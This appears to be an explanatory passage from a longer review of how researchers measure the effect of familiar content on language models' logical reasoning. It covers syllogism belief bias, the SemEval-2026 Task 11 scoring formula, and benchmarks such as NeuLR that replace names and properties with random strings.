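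The objection is weaker against the claim that content affects a model's answers. If the researcher changes only the content and the acceptance rate moves, there is a content effect, whatever its mechanism. The objection is stronger against comparisons between models. Suppose that belief shifts the threshold by one standard deviation, centred on the neutral point, in two models with d′ of 2 and 4. The weaker model will have an accuracy of 81% and a content effect of 24 points. The stronger one will have an accuracy of 96% and an effect of only 6 points, although belief moved its threshold just as far. Poddar and colleagues found smaller effects in more accurate models and inferred that better reasoning reduces reliance on content. Part of that relationship is arithmetic, because a model with 99% accuracy on a balanced test cannot have an effect larger than 2 points.

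### Comparing answers item by item

Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right, and also 80 of their neutral twins, in which invented words replace the subject words. The gap in accuracy is zero even if the model fails on a different 20 problems each time, which would mean that the content changed 40 answers, rather than on the same 20, which would mean that it changed none. Poddar and colleagues found this cancellation when they compared prompts. Adding four solved examples lowered average accuracy by less than 4 points, yet 1,332 of 6,720 answers changed, 786 from right to wrong and 546 from wrong to right.

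The remedy is to count how often a model gives the same answer to both versions of a problem. In the same study, which paired 40 syllogisms with nonsense versions, this consistency ranged from 76% for Llama 3.1 8B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A model can be consistent and still reason badly. Llama 3.2 3B was 92% consistent but only 59% accurate, because it rejected nearly every syllogism and so usually rejected both versions.

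Correcting for chance agreement helps compare the models' consistency. If a model accepts a proportion *p* of each version and its two answers are unrelated, they will agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². For Llama 3.2 3B, with *p* at about 0.09, that is 84%. Llama 3.3 70B accepted about 27% of the problems, so its chance agreement was 61%, and its consistency was 81%. Each model's consistency was therefore about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, although the raw figures are 11 points apart.

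Many systems choose their words partly at random, so some answers will change even if the researcher repeats the same question. Poddar and colleagues dealt with this by asking each question up to ten times and taking the majority answer. A researcher can also measure how often answers change between identical runs, and attribute only the changes beyond that rate to content.

### How much of the effect is noise

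A cell's accuracy is an estimate from a limited number of items. If the true accuracy is *p* and the cell has *n* items, its standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 50 items and 95% accuracy, this is about 3 points. The difference between two such cells has a standard error √2 times as large, or about 4.4 points. The simple measure uses all four cells, so its standard error is again about 3 points, and an effect of less than about 6 points could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 475 items per cell, or 1,900 in total.

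Accuracies closer to 50% are noisier. With 50 items per cell, the invented model's effect of 24 points would have a standard error of 5 and be clearly above zero. Its interaction index of 16 would have a standard error of 10, which is too large to rule out zero. These calculations treat the items as independent. When items come in sets that share the same nouns, the researcher should estimate the error by resampling whole sets.

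Noise is a bigger problem for measures that ignore the direction of a difference. If a model is equally accurate in every cell, it will by chance score higher on the supporting items in some tests and on the conflicting items in others, so the signed differences will average out to zero but their absolute values will not. With 50 items per cell and 95% accuracy, the average absolute difference between two cells is about 3.5 points, even if content has no effect on the model.

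### SemEval-2026 Task 11

Task 11 of SemEval, a competition in early 2026, used such a measure. SemEval is a series of workshops at which research teams build systems for the same language-processing tasks. In Task 11, systems had to judge whether syllogisms were valid, regardless of whether the content was plausible. Subtask 1 used English syllogisms. Subtask 2 added irrelevant premises and also required systems to pick out the premises that the conclusion needed. Subtasks 3 and 4 repeated these tests in twelve languages, including Chinese, Swahili and Telugu, although the training data was only in English.

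According to *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues, 2026), the organisers supplied 80 pilot and 960 training syllogisms and tested Subtask 1 systems on 191 others. The wording varies much more than in the classic experiments. In one training item, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish "belong to the class of mammals". The conclusion, that every canine is a mammal, is true but does not follow from the premises.

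The organisers define the content effect in terms of the accuracy A in each cell:

- intra-plausibility effect: ½(|A(VB) − A(IB)| + |A(VU) − A(IU)|)
- cross-plausibility effect: ½(|A(VB) − A(VU)| + |A(IB) − A(IU)|)
- total content effect: the average of the two

The invented model has cell accuracies of 96, 80, 60 and 92, so all three equal 24, as does the simple measure. They agree because the model is more accurate on each supporting cell than on either conflicting cell. For a model that always answers "valid", the intra-plausibility effect is 100, the cross-plausibility effect is 0 and the total is 50. The official measure therefore penalises response bias as well as belief bias, and the total alone does not distinguish them.

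The total can be misleadingly large even when believability hardly affects accuracy. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, had a language model extract the logical structure of each training syllogism and a program called Z3 check whether the conclusion followed. The system was right on 50.5% of valid believable arguments, 53.9% of valid unbelievable ones, 98.0% of invalid believable ones and 97.2% of invalid unbelievable ones. The simple measure gives an effect of −2 points, whereas the official effect was 26. Accuracy was lower on valid arguments because the language model sometimes misread a premise, which usually made a valid argument look invalid but rarely made an invalid one look valid.

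#### A score that falls steeply

The organisers' page describes the ranking only as a ratio of accuracy to total content effect. The formula, which Akinfaderin and Diallo state in full, is

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + effect)).

The entry by Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), described in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, had an accuracy of 96.34 and an effect of 2.15. The logarithmic formula gives the reported score of 44.86, but dividing accuracy by effect happens to give almost the same number, 44.81. The results of a second entry, from the UFAL-CUNI team at Charles University in Prague, rule out this plain ratio. With an accuracy of 95.29 and an effect of 3.21, the formula gives 39.1, in line with the official 39.08, whereas the ratio would be 29.7.

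The logarithm makes the first few points of effect extremely expensive:

| Total content effect (points) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score as a percentage of accuracy | 100 | 71 | 59 | 48 | 36 | 29 | 23 |

With about 48 test items in each cell, a single mistake produces a content effect of about 1 point. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of the leaderboard, in which two entries with one error in 191 (99.48% accuracy) scored 57.68. Another entry made four errors but scored 95.81, because its content effect was only 0.02. Its errors must have been spread almost evenly over the four cells, so they cancelled out.

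The score can also be almost the same for very different systems. One model that Abi Akl and colleagues trained had 93.19% accuracy, a content effect of 9.57 and a score of 27.74. Another had only 66.49% accuracy, but its smaller content effect of 3.50 raised its score to 26.54. Someone who wanted to check arguments would be unlikely to find the two equally useful.

The UFAL-CUNI team, Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, criticised the score on statistical grounds. They proved that a model with the same true accuracy *a* in every cell should still show an average effect of about

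200√(*a*(1 − *a*)/(π*N*)) points,

where *N* is the number of items per cell. For 98% accuracy on the Subtask 1 test, this is 2.3 points, enough to reduce the score to less than half of a perfect one. They also simulated many models that content did not affect and compared them with the actual entries. Only four entries had an effect significantly larger than the simulated models would produce by chance. For a model as accurate as the one by Li and colleagues, the formula predicts an average effect of 3.1 points from noise alone, so their 2.15 is no evidence of any content effect.

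Kartáč and colleagues calculate that even on a larger test of 1,000 items, one error would lower an otherwise perfect system's score by more than 15 points. A better ranking might list accuracy and the signed effect separately, each with a margin of error, and treat entries as tied when their margins overlap.

### What a perfect score shows

At least nine of the 35 entries in Subtask 1 scored 100. Two scored 100 in Subtask 2 and three in Subtask 3, while the best score in Subtask 4 was 97.18. Several of these systems with scores of 100 did not use a language model to judge validity.

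Muhamad and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to rewrite each argument in a standard form with letters for the nouns, such as "All B are A. All C are A. All C are B." Ordinary code then identified the type of each statement and the position of the shared term, and looked up the result in a table of the 24 valid forms. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, also combined extraction with a table of 24 forms and scored 100 on Subtask 1.

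Such a table produces the same verdict for spaniels and blargs because it contains no nouns. The logic in these systems comes from the people who wrote the table. The language model has to recognise that, for instance, "Under no circumstances is a flower a tree" means "No flowers are trees". Doing this without error on 191 varied arguments is an achievement in reading, and content could have interfered. In the system by Akinfaderin and Diallo, Z3 broke ties among five language-model classifiers, and its result wrongly overrode the majority 11 times, always after a misreading. Eight of those arguments had unbelievable content, though 11 cases are too few to establish a pattern.

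Two teams also had the same language model judge validity directly. The Gemini results below are for the 191 test items, and the Qwen results, from Kartáč and colleagues, are for 500 training items.

| Language model | What judged validity | Accuracy (%) | Total content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Table of valid forms | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | The model, from the original text | 98.43 | 2.13 |
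| Qwen3 4B | Theorem prover | 95.83 | 2.28 |
| Qwen3 4B | The model, from the original text | 84.17 | 14.67 |
| Qwen3 4B | The model, from logical formulas | 79.22 | 20.21 |

Qwen3 4B was much better at translating arguments into logic than at judging them. Content affected it most when it judged the formulas, perhaps because they still contained words such as "computer" as labels. Gemini 3 Flash did nearly as well alone as with the table, and at its accuracy, noise would produce an effect of about 2.13. The gap between scores of 100 and 45.74 therefore greatly exaggerates the difference between using it alone and using it with the table.

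At least one of Gemini's errors is also debatable. It accepted the argument "No bikes are cars; every bike is a vehicle; so some vehicles are bikes", an error Muhamad and colleagues attributed to the plausible conclusion. But the conclusion follows from the second premise alone, because the task assumes that every category has members. The answer key marks the argument invalid because "bikes" appears in all three statements, so it is not a proper syllogism. Kartáč and colleagues found similar cases, and found that 10 of their system's 21 errors on the training items came from wrong labels. A perfect score on Subtask 1 therefore means agreement with the key's definition of a valid syllogism, and a table of standard forms matches that definition almost by design.

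Li and colleagues instead fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, on syllogisms with abstract placeholders in place of real-world nouns, then had the model judge the test items itself. Its 96.34% accuracy is lower than the table's 100%, but it is better evidence on whether a language model can learn to judge by form. They also combined this model with a stronger commercial one that had made a single error, and the merged answers scored 100. The two models' accuracies imply that they disagreed on eight items, and the merged answers matched the fine-tuned model's only on the one item that model got right. Unless a rule fixed in advance picked out that item, the perfect score is weak evidence about either model.

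A trained network can reach 100 without a table or a partner. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, fine-tuned small models that classify text but do not generate it. For Subtask 1 they trained on about 23,500 syllogisms, mostly computer-generated from all 256 forms, some with gibberish or symbols in place of nouns. This data was enough for a perfect score even without their special training method, which penalised differences between the cells. They credit the symbolic examples with much of their success in Subtask 3, but the evidence is weak, since adding the symbols corrected two answers in one comparison and made one answer wrong in another.

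These networks may have learned the equivalent of a hand-written table, since their training covered every form a syllogism can take. Longer arguments would be a stricter test. Bertolazzi and colleagues trained a model on nonsense syllogisms, and it did noticeably worse on longer arguments.

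## Replacing names, species and properties with random strings

Researchers can remove the words that beliefs attach to, rather than set belief against logic. The argument about blargs does this on a small scale, and a program can produce thousands of such problems by replacing the words in meaningful ones. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023) built the NeuLR dataset this way in *Are Large Language Models Really Good Logical Reasoners?*, because they wanted to keep content from influencing a model's reasoning and suspected that popular benchmarks overlap with the models' training data. NeuLR contains 3,000 items, 1,000 each for deduction, induction and abduction.

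### Building NeuLR

The deductive and inductive items come from bAbI, a collection of 20 simple types of question. In *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) generated the questions with a program that simulates a small world of people, places and objects. Task 15 tests deduction, using facts such as "Sheep are afraid of wolves" and "Gertrude is a sheep". Task 16 tests induction. If Lily is a white swan and Greg is also a swan, the expected answer is that Greg is white.

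These tasks have a tiny vocabulary. According to *Selection-Inference* (2022), the answer in task 15 is always sheep, cat, mouse or wolf, and in task 16 it is always yellow, gray, green or white. A model that has learned this in training can guess correctly about a quarter of the time without reading the facts. The questions have been public since 2015, and papers still use them unchanged, as *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering* (2025) does with task 15.

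Weston and colleagues had already tried disguising the words. They released the tasks in English, in Hindi, and in a version with shuffled English words that people could not read. They expected a good learning program to do about equally well on all three, but did not expect this of a program that relied on outside resources. A modern language model does rely on outside resources, because it uses what it learned from its training text on every problem.

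For abduction, Xu and colleagues used problems that Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) created for *ProofWriter*. Each problem has a set *C* of facts and rules and a statement *Q* that does not follow from them. The task is to find a missing fact *f*, other than *Q* itself, such that *C* and *f* together imply *Q*. Suppose that *C* contains one fact and two rules:

- Erin is young.
- If someone is young and not kind, then they are big.
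- If someone is big and young, then they are quiet.

Adding "Erin is big" is enough to prove that Erin is quiet. Adding "Erin is not kind" also works, because it implies that she is big. To find every correct answer, Tafjord and colleagues listed all the facts that the small vocabulary allows and tested each with a theorem prover. In the dataset with the longest proofs, questions have 1.2 correct answers on average and range from none to nine. This is a narrow kind of abduction, because any fact that completes the proof counts as correct, however implausible it is as an explanation.

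Xu and colleagues then replaced three types of word. Each string consists of a prefix for the type and six random characters, which can be capital letters, small letters or digits:

| Type of word | Prefix | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Name | NP | Bob → NPuF52pT |
| Species | SP | sheep → SP7gfO2k |
| Property | ADP | big → ADPPT01mx |

Each prefix has 62⁶, or about 57 billion, possible endings. The prompt begins with a short note that the content is neutral and that strings starting with SP stand for species, NP for names and ADP for properties.

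### One problem in two versions

The left column below shows a bAbI problem that Xu and colleagues print in full. The right column shows the same problem after applying their method, with strings made up for this example.

| | Original | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sheep are afraid of wolves. | SPq7RwK2 are afraid of SPm4TzB9. |
| 2 | Mice are afraid of wolves. | SPx0HdL5 are afraid of SPm4TzB9. |
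| 3 | Winona is a sheep. | NPt6JcW1 is a SPq7RwK2. |
| 4 | Gertrude is a sheep. | NPr2XkD8 is a SPq7RwK2. |
| 5 | Wolves are afraid of sheep. | SPm4TzB9 are afraid of SPq7RwK2. |
| 6 | Emily is a sheep. | NPh9QsF4 is a SPq7RwK2. |
| 7 | Cats are afraid of sheep. | SPb8NvG3 are afraid of SPq7RwK2. |
| 8 | Jessica is a sheep. | NPz5MgV7 is a SPq7RwK2. |
| Question | What is Jessica afraid of? | What is NPz5MgV7 afraid of? |
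| Answer | Wolf | SPm4TzB9 |

The program first lists the content words, here four names and four species, and treats "wolf" and "wolves" as one word. It then draws a random string for each word and substitutes the strings everywhere, including in the question and the answer key.

The solution is the same in both versions. Line 8 gives Jessica's species, line 1 gives what that species is afraid of, and the other six lines are irrelevant. But in the original, a reader who knows about sheep and wolves needs only line 8. The older OpenAI model text-davinci-003 answered "wolves", explaining that wolves are known predators of sheep. When ChatGPT was shown no solved examples, it answered that Jessica was afraid of nothing, explaining that the facts did not mention a natural predator. Both models drew on knowledge about animals, which led text-davinci-003 to the right answer and ChatGPT to a wrong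 one.

If the question were about a wolf, the correct answer would be "sheep", and the same knowledge would suggest the wrong answer. The original passage can therefore produce a supporting item or a conflicting item, depending on the question. In the neutral version, prior knowledge gives no clue to what an SPm4TzB9 fears.

### What the recipe leaves in place

NeuLR replaces names, species and properties with random strings but keeps the verbs and grammar, which can still reveal the answer. In the problem above, only sheep and wolves frighten anyone. Jessica is a sheep, and animals are not usually afraid of their own kind, so the answer must be wolves. This elimination doesn't use line 1, and it works just as well on the strings because "afraid of" keeps its ordinary meaning.

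The prefix also narrows the possible answers from the eight different strings in the neutral passage to four, because the animals in it fear only species. The grammar already provides most of this information, since a species always follows "is a" and a name never does, so the prefixes mainly make the text easier to read. They also carry some meaning of their own, because linguists use NP for "noun phrase" and ADP as a label for prepositions.

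The neutral version is easier than the original in one respect, because NeuLR uses the same string for "mouse" and "mice", whereas a reader of the original has to know that one is the plural of the other. A simple text search can therefore solve the problem by finding the line that begins "NPz5MgV7 is a", copying the string that follows, and looking for a line that begins with that string. This search follows the logical form, but a problem it can solve is a very easy test of the ability to do so.

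### Other kinds of replacement

Researchers have replaced words in several other ways. The table shows what each would do to two of the facts about Jessica.

| Replacement | "Sheep are afraid of wolves" | "Jessica is a sheep" |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | A are afraid of B | C is an A |
| Numbered labels | e1 are afraid of e2 | e3 is an e1 |
| Nonce words | Tarvels are afraid of dorbs | Mipple is a tarvel |
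| Invented natural-sounding names | Sheep are afraid of wolves | Jorissa is a sheep |
| Real words in false roles | Wolves are afraid of mice | Jessica is a wolf |

Single letters are short and easily recognised as placeholders, and Ozeki and colleagues used them in some of their syllogisms. But there are only 26 letters, and "A" and "I" are also English words. Using letters prevents a model from relying on its beliefs about the content, but it could still recall the answer, since logic textbooks also print the standard syllogisms in letters.

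Numbered labels never run out, and they can show the type of thing each stands for. Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners*, used labels such as e1 and e2 for entities and r1 and r2 for relations. They preferred these to random letters such as "lnqgv", which the models handled less well. But the numbers suggest an order, so a researcher should not assign them in the order in which the words matter to the proof.

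Nonce words fit into English sentences without adjustment, since "a tarvel" and "two tarvels" are grammatical. Lampinen et al. and Bertolazzi et al. both used them for syllogisms. However, a pronounceable word often resembles a real one and may carry over some of its meaning. Researchers who invent nonce words by hand also tend to reuse a short list.

Invented names that sound natural prevent a model from recalling facts about a real person or place, and they make longer stories easier to follow than random strings would. But a name such as "Jorissa" still suggests a woman, and the rest of the sentence keeps its meaning.

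Shuffling real words, instead of replacing them with random strings, rules out unfamiliar vocabulary as the cause of a drop in accuracy. Tang and colleagues did this with family relations, turning "mother" into "sister", "parent" into "brother" and "female" into "male". The rule that a female parent is a mother then becomes the rule that a male brother is a sister. Such items are not neutral, because they conflict with the words' ordinary meanings.

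### Choosing which words to replace

Entity names, such as "Alice", refer to things, and relation names, such as "mother of", describe how things are connected. A researcher should replace the names that let a solver answer without using the premises.

Tang and colleagues used artificial family trees of 26 people. The problems gave each person's sex and parents, along with rules for 28 other relations. According to one rule, if Lisa is Alice's sister and Alice is Bob's mother, then Lisa is Bob's aunt. Anyone who knows the word "aunt" can ignore this rule, even if "Lisa" is replaced with "e1", and Tang and colleagues found that replacing people's names had little effect. If "aunt" is replaced with "r14", however, the solver has to look up the rule.

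Replacing the names of relations with symbols doesn't remove all the familiar content if people's first names remain. In Tang and colleagues' worked examples, r1 is true of Philipp and Patrick, while r2 is true of Luisa and Amelie. A model could guess that r1 means "male" and r2 means "female", and work out some of the other relations from there. Replacing the first names as well would prevent this.

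For problems from ProofWriter, Tang and colleagues replaced the entities and kept the relations. In one item, the cow is round, and anyone who is round likes the squirrel, so the cow likes the squirrel. In the neutral version, e14 is e2, and anyone who is e2 likes e26. Keeping the verbs "likes", "needs" and "sees" does little harm because the original was already close to neutral, as no one has beliefs about whether round cows like squirrels. In the problem about Jessica, by contrast, replacing the species matters most, because "Sheep r1 wolves" would still make a reader think of predators.

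### Meanings that a problem needs

Some words cannot be replaced with random strings because the correct answer depends on them. The clearest cases are logical words such as "all", "not", "if" and "or", without which an argument has no logical form to test. Pairs such as "bigger" and "smaller" must also stay. The inference from "seas are bigger than puddles" to "puddles are smaller than seas" depends on the two words being opposites, so it would no longer be valid if random strings replaced them.

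Other problems rely on unstated facts. In one that Xu and colleagues took from another dataset, the given facts include that music can express feelings, and the question is whether jazz can. The answer is yes only because jazz is music. If unrelated strings replaced "jazz" and "music", nothing would connect the question to the facts, and the correct answer would become "unknown". Tang and colleagues likewise left their commonsense questions in ordinary words, because choosing water to put out a kitchen fire requires knowing what water does.

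Sometimes a researcher can add the missing knowledge as a premise. "Jazz is a kind of music" would repair the first problem, and the family trees work with r1 and r2 because the prompt includes the rules for every inferred relation. With the premise added, however, the problem no longer tests whether a model can supply the missing fact, only whether it can use it.

Replacing words causes more problems for inductive items. Seeing one white swan is a reason to expect the next to be white, because birds of a species often share a colour, but seeing one injured swan is no reason to expect the next to be injured. NeuLR replaces both the colour and the word "color", so the question becomes what "property" a second member of the species has. The expected answer is the first member's property, but nothing in the item shows that members of a species share that sort of property, so a cautious reasoner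 could fairly decline to answer. These items test whether a model copies a property from one member of a category to another, which is only a small part of inductive reasoning.

### Rules for making neutral items

Researchers now generate neutral problems from scratch, as in the more recent benchmark ScaleLogic. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built it for *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, which studies how the amount of training a model needs grows with the length of the proofs. Each problem lists facts and rules about one or two people, then several candidate conclusions, exactly one of which follows. A program works backwards from each conclusion, inventing rules and facts that would prove it. It then breaks every proof but one, for instance by deleting a randomly chosen fact or rule.

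The properties are random strings of five letters, so a typical fact looks like "Alice is abcde" and a typical rule like "If anyone is abcde, then they are bcdef". The people keep ordinary first names, from a list of 26 running from Alice to Zach. Keeping these names is harmless because a person's name is unrelated to whether they are abcde.

#### One string for each word

Every word should keep the same string throughout an item, and no two words should share one. If the replacement *g* follows this rule, and the problem states everything the answer depends on, then the premises *P* imply the conclusion *Q* exactly when *g*(*P*) implies *g*(*Q*). A valid argument about mice can become invalid if "mouse" and "mice" receive different strings, and an invalid argument can become valid if two words receive the same string. For example, if "roses" and "flowers" were both replaced with "X", the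 invalid argument that roses are flowers because both need water would conclude "X are X", which is always true.

#### Fresh strings for every item

Wang and colleagues reassign names and properties for each problem. This is essential when the problems are also used for training. One of their training runs used about 25,000 problems, enough for a model to learn habits about particular words if the vocabulary stayed the same. Reassignment also matters for tests, because a model can memorise fixed items even when their strings are random. NeuLR's 3,000 items are fixed, so a model trained on a web page that contains them could memorise SP1Ggwz1 as easily as "sheep". Researchers can avoid this by publishing the program that generates the items and drawing new ones for each test.

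#### No accidental words

Random strings sometimes spell real words. There are 26⁵, or about 11.9 million, five-letter strings. If a dictionary lists 12,000 five-letter words, about one string in a thousand will be a word, and about 5% of problems with 50 such strings will contain at least one. Shorter words inside a string are much more common. For example, one of the species in NeuLR's sample item is SPFURodYs, which contains "FUR". Models can also mistake a string for a word it resembles. In an example from Tang and colleagues, ChatGPT read "atis" as "artist" and "inely" as "inner circle", then reasoned about artists and their muses. A researcher can check each string against a word list or leave out the vowels, but should also read some of the models' answers to look for such misreadings.

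#### An automatic check

A program should confirm that the answer is still correct. Wang and colleagues gave 1,000 problems from every configuration in their experiments to Z3, the logic solver that one of the SemEval teams also used. Z3 confirmed that in every problem the conclusion marked correct followed from the facts and none of the others did. Their description suggests that the solver worked from the underlying formulas. If so, the check would not catch a mistake in turning the formulas into English, such as a missed plural. When the neutral items come from existing text, a second check is to change every string back into its original word and compare the result with the original text.

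Neither check detects shortcuts in the structure of the problems. If the program always broke a proof at its first step, a model could look only at that step. So Wang and colleagues choose the broken step at random and shuffle the facts and the candidate conclusions.

#### A matched original for each item

A score on neutral items doesn't show how much the missing content mattered, because the items may be hard even with familiar content. To measure the effect, the researcher needs to test the same model on the meaningful version of each item, with the same form, length, order and prompt. If the neutral prompt includes a note about prefixes, the original should have a comparable note. The scoring method should also match. *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering* scores task 15 by checking which of the possible answers the model rates most probable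 as the next token. That works for "wolf" and "sheep", but it could fail for strings that take up several tokens and all begin with SP.

Few studies match their items this closely. Xu and colleagues report no scores on the originals of NeuLR's 3,000 items. They tested the same models on ordinary bAbI problems, but two of the three models saw only 100 problems per task, and the prompts had no note about the content. Tang and colleagues made the meaningful and symbolic versions from the same family trees. In their main comparison, however, they presented the meaningful version in English sentences and the symbolic version in logical notation, the format that suited the models better in each case. The gap between the scores therefore reflects the format as well as the words. For one of the trees, they also tested both versions in both formats, which allows a fairer comparison.

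## How scores change when the words lose their meaning

If language models reasoned purely by logical form, replacing the words in a problem with random strings would not change their scores. When researchers tried this in 2022 and 2023, scores collapsed on some tasks, barely moved on others and rose on a few. The models they tested are long out of date, so the scores don't show what models can do now. But comparing results across tasks still helps to explain when familiar words aid a model and when they hinder it.

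### NeuLR and the problems it came from

Xu and colleagues tested Google's chatbot Bard, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and an early version of ChatGPT on NeuLR, their benchmark of problems with random strings in place of names, species and properties. They had also tested these models on ordinary problems from the three source tasks in bAbI and ProofWriter. Each cell below gives the accuracy with familiar words, then the accuracy with random strings. "One example" means that the prompt included one solved problem.

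| | text-davinci-003 (%) | ChatGPT (%) | Bard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction, no example | 85.0 → 59.0 | 38.4 → 85.2 | 79.0 → 87.4 |
| Deduction, one example | 76.0 → 69.4 | 46.4 → 69.1 | 80.0 → 93.1 |
| Induction, no example | 84.0 → 86.9 | 17.1 → 15.1 | 73.0 → 96.0 |
| Induction, one example | 81.0 → 89.6 | 24.7 → 68.6 | 44.0 → 92.6 |
| Abduction, no example | 8.0 → 6.9 | 11.6 → 11.5 | 11.0 → 7.6 |
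| Abduction, one example | 21.0 → 18.5 | 2.5 → 6.7 | 0.0 → 9.5 |

On deduction without an example, text-davinci-003 lost 26 points when random strings replaced the familiar words, while ChatGPT gained 47 and Bard gained 8. Text-davinci-003 had probably relied on familiar animals for some of its answers. Graduate students marked its work on 100 of the familiar problems and judged 85 answers correct, but 24 of those came with a faulty explanation. Its 59% on random strings is close to the 61% it both answered and explained correctly, though this may be a coincidence. But on induction, where only 67 of its 84 correct answers had a correct explanation, random strings did not lower its score.

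Knowledge of animals can also mislead a model, as when ChatGPT answered that Jessica the sheep was afraid of "nothing". It seems to have looked for a fact about predators instead of the stated fact about fear. A meaningless label such as SPq7RwK2 would not prompt this mistake.

However, one answer cannot account for a gain of 47 points. Besides their wording, the two tests differed in their items, and only the neutral prompts included a note about their content. That note may have kept ChatGPT from using background information about animals and led it to answer with the name of a species. Small changes to the prompt clearly affected scores, since adding one solved example to the neutral prompt lowered ChatGPT's deduction score by 16 points.

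Text-davinci-003 and Bard also answered only 100 problems from each source task, so their deduction scores with familiar words have a standard error of about 4 points. Bard's 8-point gain is therefore borderline statistically, but text-davinci-003's 26-point loss is far too large to be chance.

On induction, Bard scored much higher with random strings than with familiar words. ChatGPT scored below 20% with both until it was given a solved example, which raised its score to 69% with random strings but only to 25% with familiar words. The expected answer doesn't strictly follow from the facts, so a model that tends to avoid unsupported answers may need an example to learn that it should guess. It is less clear why the example helped so little when the problem was about real animals. Perhaps ChatGPT generalised less readily there because it had learned that animals of the same species can differ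 in colour, but had learned nothing similar about random strings.

The abduction scores are too low to be informative. Without an example, no model exceeded 12% on either version, so random strings could not have lowered the scores much. Prior knowledge was also of little use on the familiar versions, because it can't settle whether a statement such as "Erin is big" is true.

Xu and colleagues point out that induction was the easiest of the three types of reasoning in NeuLR but the hardest across the 15 ordinary datasets they tested. Only two of those datasets tested induction. One was CLUTRR, a set of stories about family relationships, on which the three models scored between 6% and 23% without an example, and NeuLR has nothing like it. On the other, bAbI task 16, text-davinci-003 scored 84% with familiar words. The change in ranking therefore comes largely from the choice of datasets,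 and is not evidence that neutral content makes induction easier.

### Family relations with and without their names

Tang and colleagues made a closer comparison with their family trees, which had a meaningful version and a symbolic one with labels such as r3 for the relations. There were three tasks:

- Deduction: use the family facts and the 28 rules to decide whether a statement such as "Gabriel is uncle of Lea" is true. Half of the statements were false. The researchers made these by replacing one of the people in a true statement with someone else at random.
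- Induction: work out the rule for a relation from examples, by filling the gaps in a template. For "aunt", the gaps take "parent" or its inverse, and "male" or "female".
- Abduction: pick out the rule and the facts that explain a given statement, such as that Laura is Felix's mother.

The table gives the averages over ten family trees when the prompt contained no solved examples.

| | Deduction (%) | Induction (%) | Abduction (%) |
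|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, meaningful | 66.1 | 36.4 | 2.9 |
| ChatGPT, symbolic | 52.6 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4, meaningful | 79.2 | 52.5 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4, symbolic | 68.8 | 9.3 | 25.0 |
| Random guessing | 50.1 | 3.6 | – |
| Conventional logic programs | 100 | 57.1 | 100 |

Without the relation names, ChatGPT did little better than guessing on deduction. GPT-4 still did clearly better than chance, but solved examples helped it only when the words had meaning. With examples that spelled out the reasoning, GPT-4 reached 91.1% on the meaningful version and 67.6% on the symbolic one.

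Scores fell most on induction, because a relation's familiar name can almost reveal the rule. Anyone who knows the word "grandmother" can fill the gaps in the template with "parent", "parent" and "female". If the relation is called r8, the model has to find the rule by comparing facts about many people.

The abduction results are less consistent. GPT-4 did about equally well on both versions without examples, but with examples it scored 69.2% on the meaningful version and 44.2% on the symbolic one. ChatGPT with examples scored 21.8% and 18.2% in the main results, but its tree-by-tree results in the appendix average 9.8% on both versions. Tang and colleagues also tried smaller trees, with about 12 people, and concluded that meaning still helped. On these trees, GPT-4 scored higher on the meaningful version (59.8% against 46.7%), but ChatGPT scored higher on the symbolic one (9.8% against 5.4%).

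#### Taking the rules away

A gap between the two versions could mean that symbols make rules harder to follow, or that the models never needed the rules in the meaningful version because they already knew what an aunt was. To find out which, Tang and colleagues removed the rules from the deduction problems and the facts from the induction problems. They also tested a counter-commonsense version that swapped the meanings of the family words. The figures below are from their results for the first of the ten trees. The deduction prompts included worked examples. I give the induction scores as the number of correct rules out of 28, inferred from the published percentages.

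| | ChatGPT, deduction (%) | GPT-4, deduction (%) | ChatGPT, induction (of 28) | GPT-4, induction (of 28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful | 71.8 | 90.0 | 7 | 15 |
| Meaningful, rules or facts removed | 70.1 | 90.4 | 2 | 10 |
| Symbolic | 53.7 | 67.6 | 2 | 6 |
| Counter-commonsense | 48.9 | 73.4 | 2 | 5 |

GPT-4 did as well without the rules as with them. It still had to trace who was whose parent, but it could take the definitions of "aunt" and "nephew" from its training. In the symbolic version it had to use the rules for every definition, so the two versions tested different abilities. On induction, GPT-4 completed ten of the 28 rules without seeing any facts, more than it completed when given facts written in symbols.

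A mistake in the materials also affects this comparison. In the English version of the rules printed in the appendix, every conclusion ends in the wrong letter, so a woman who is B's parent is defined as the mother of C. The mistake was apparently in the prompts too. When asked whether Lea was Emilia's granddaughter, ChatGPT discussed what was needed "for A to be a granddaughter of D", where the rule should have had C. It then answered no, although Emilia is the parent of Alina and Alina is the parent of Lea. It answered correctly when it wasn't given the rules.

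That example comes from a further test, in which ChatGPT saw only the relevant facts and scored 72.7% with the rules and 78.2% without them. Tang and colleagues inferred that models reason better from internal knowledge than from rules in the prompt. A simpler explanation for the gap is that the rules were wrong. If anything, the mistake strengthens the finding that GPT-4 could do without the rules, since a model that followed them exactly could not have scored 90%.

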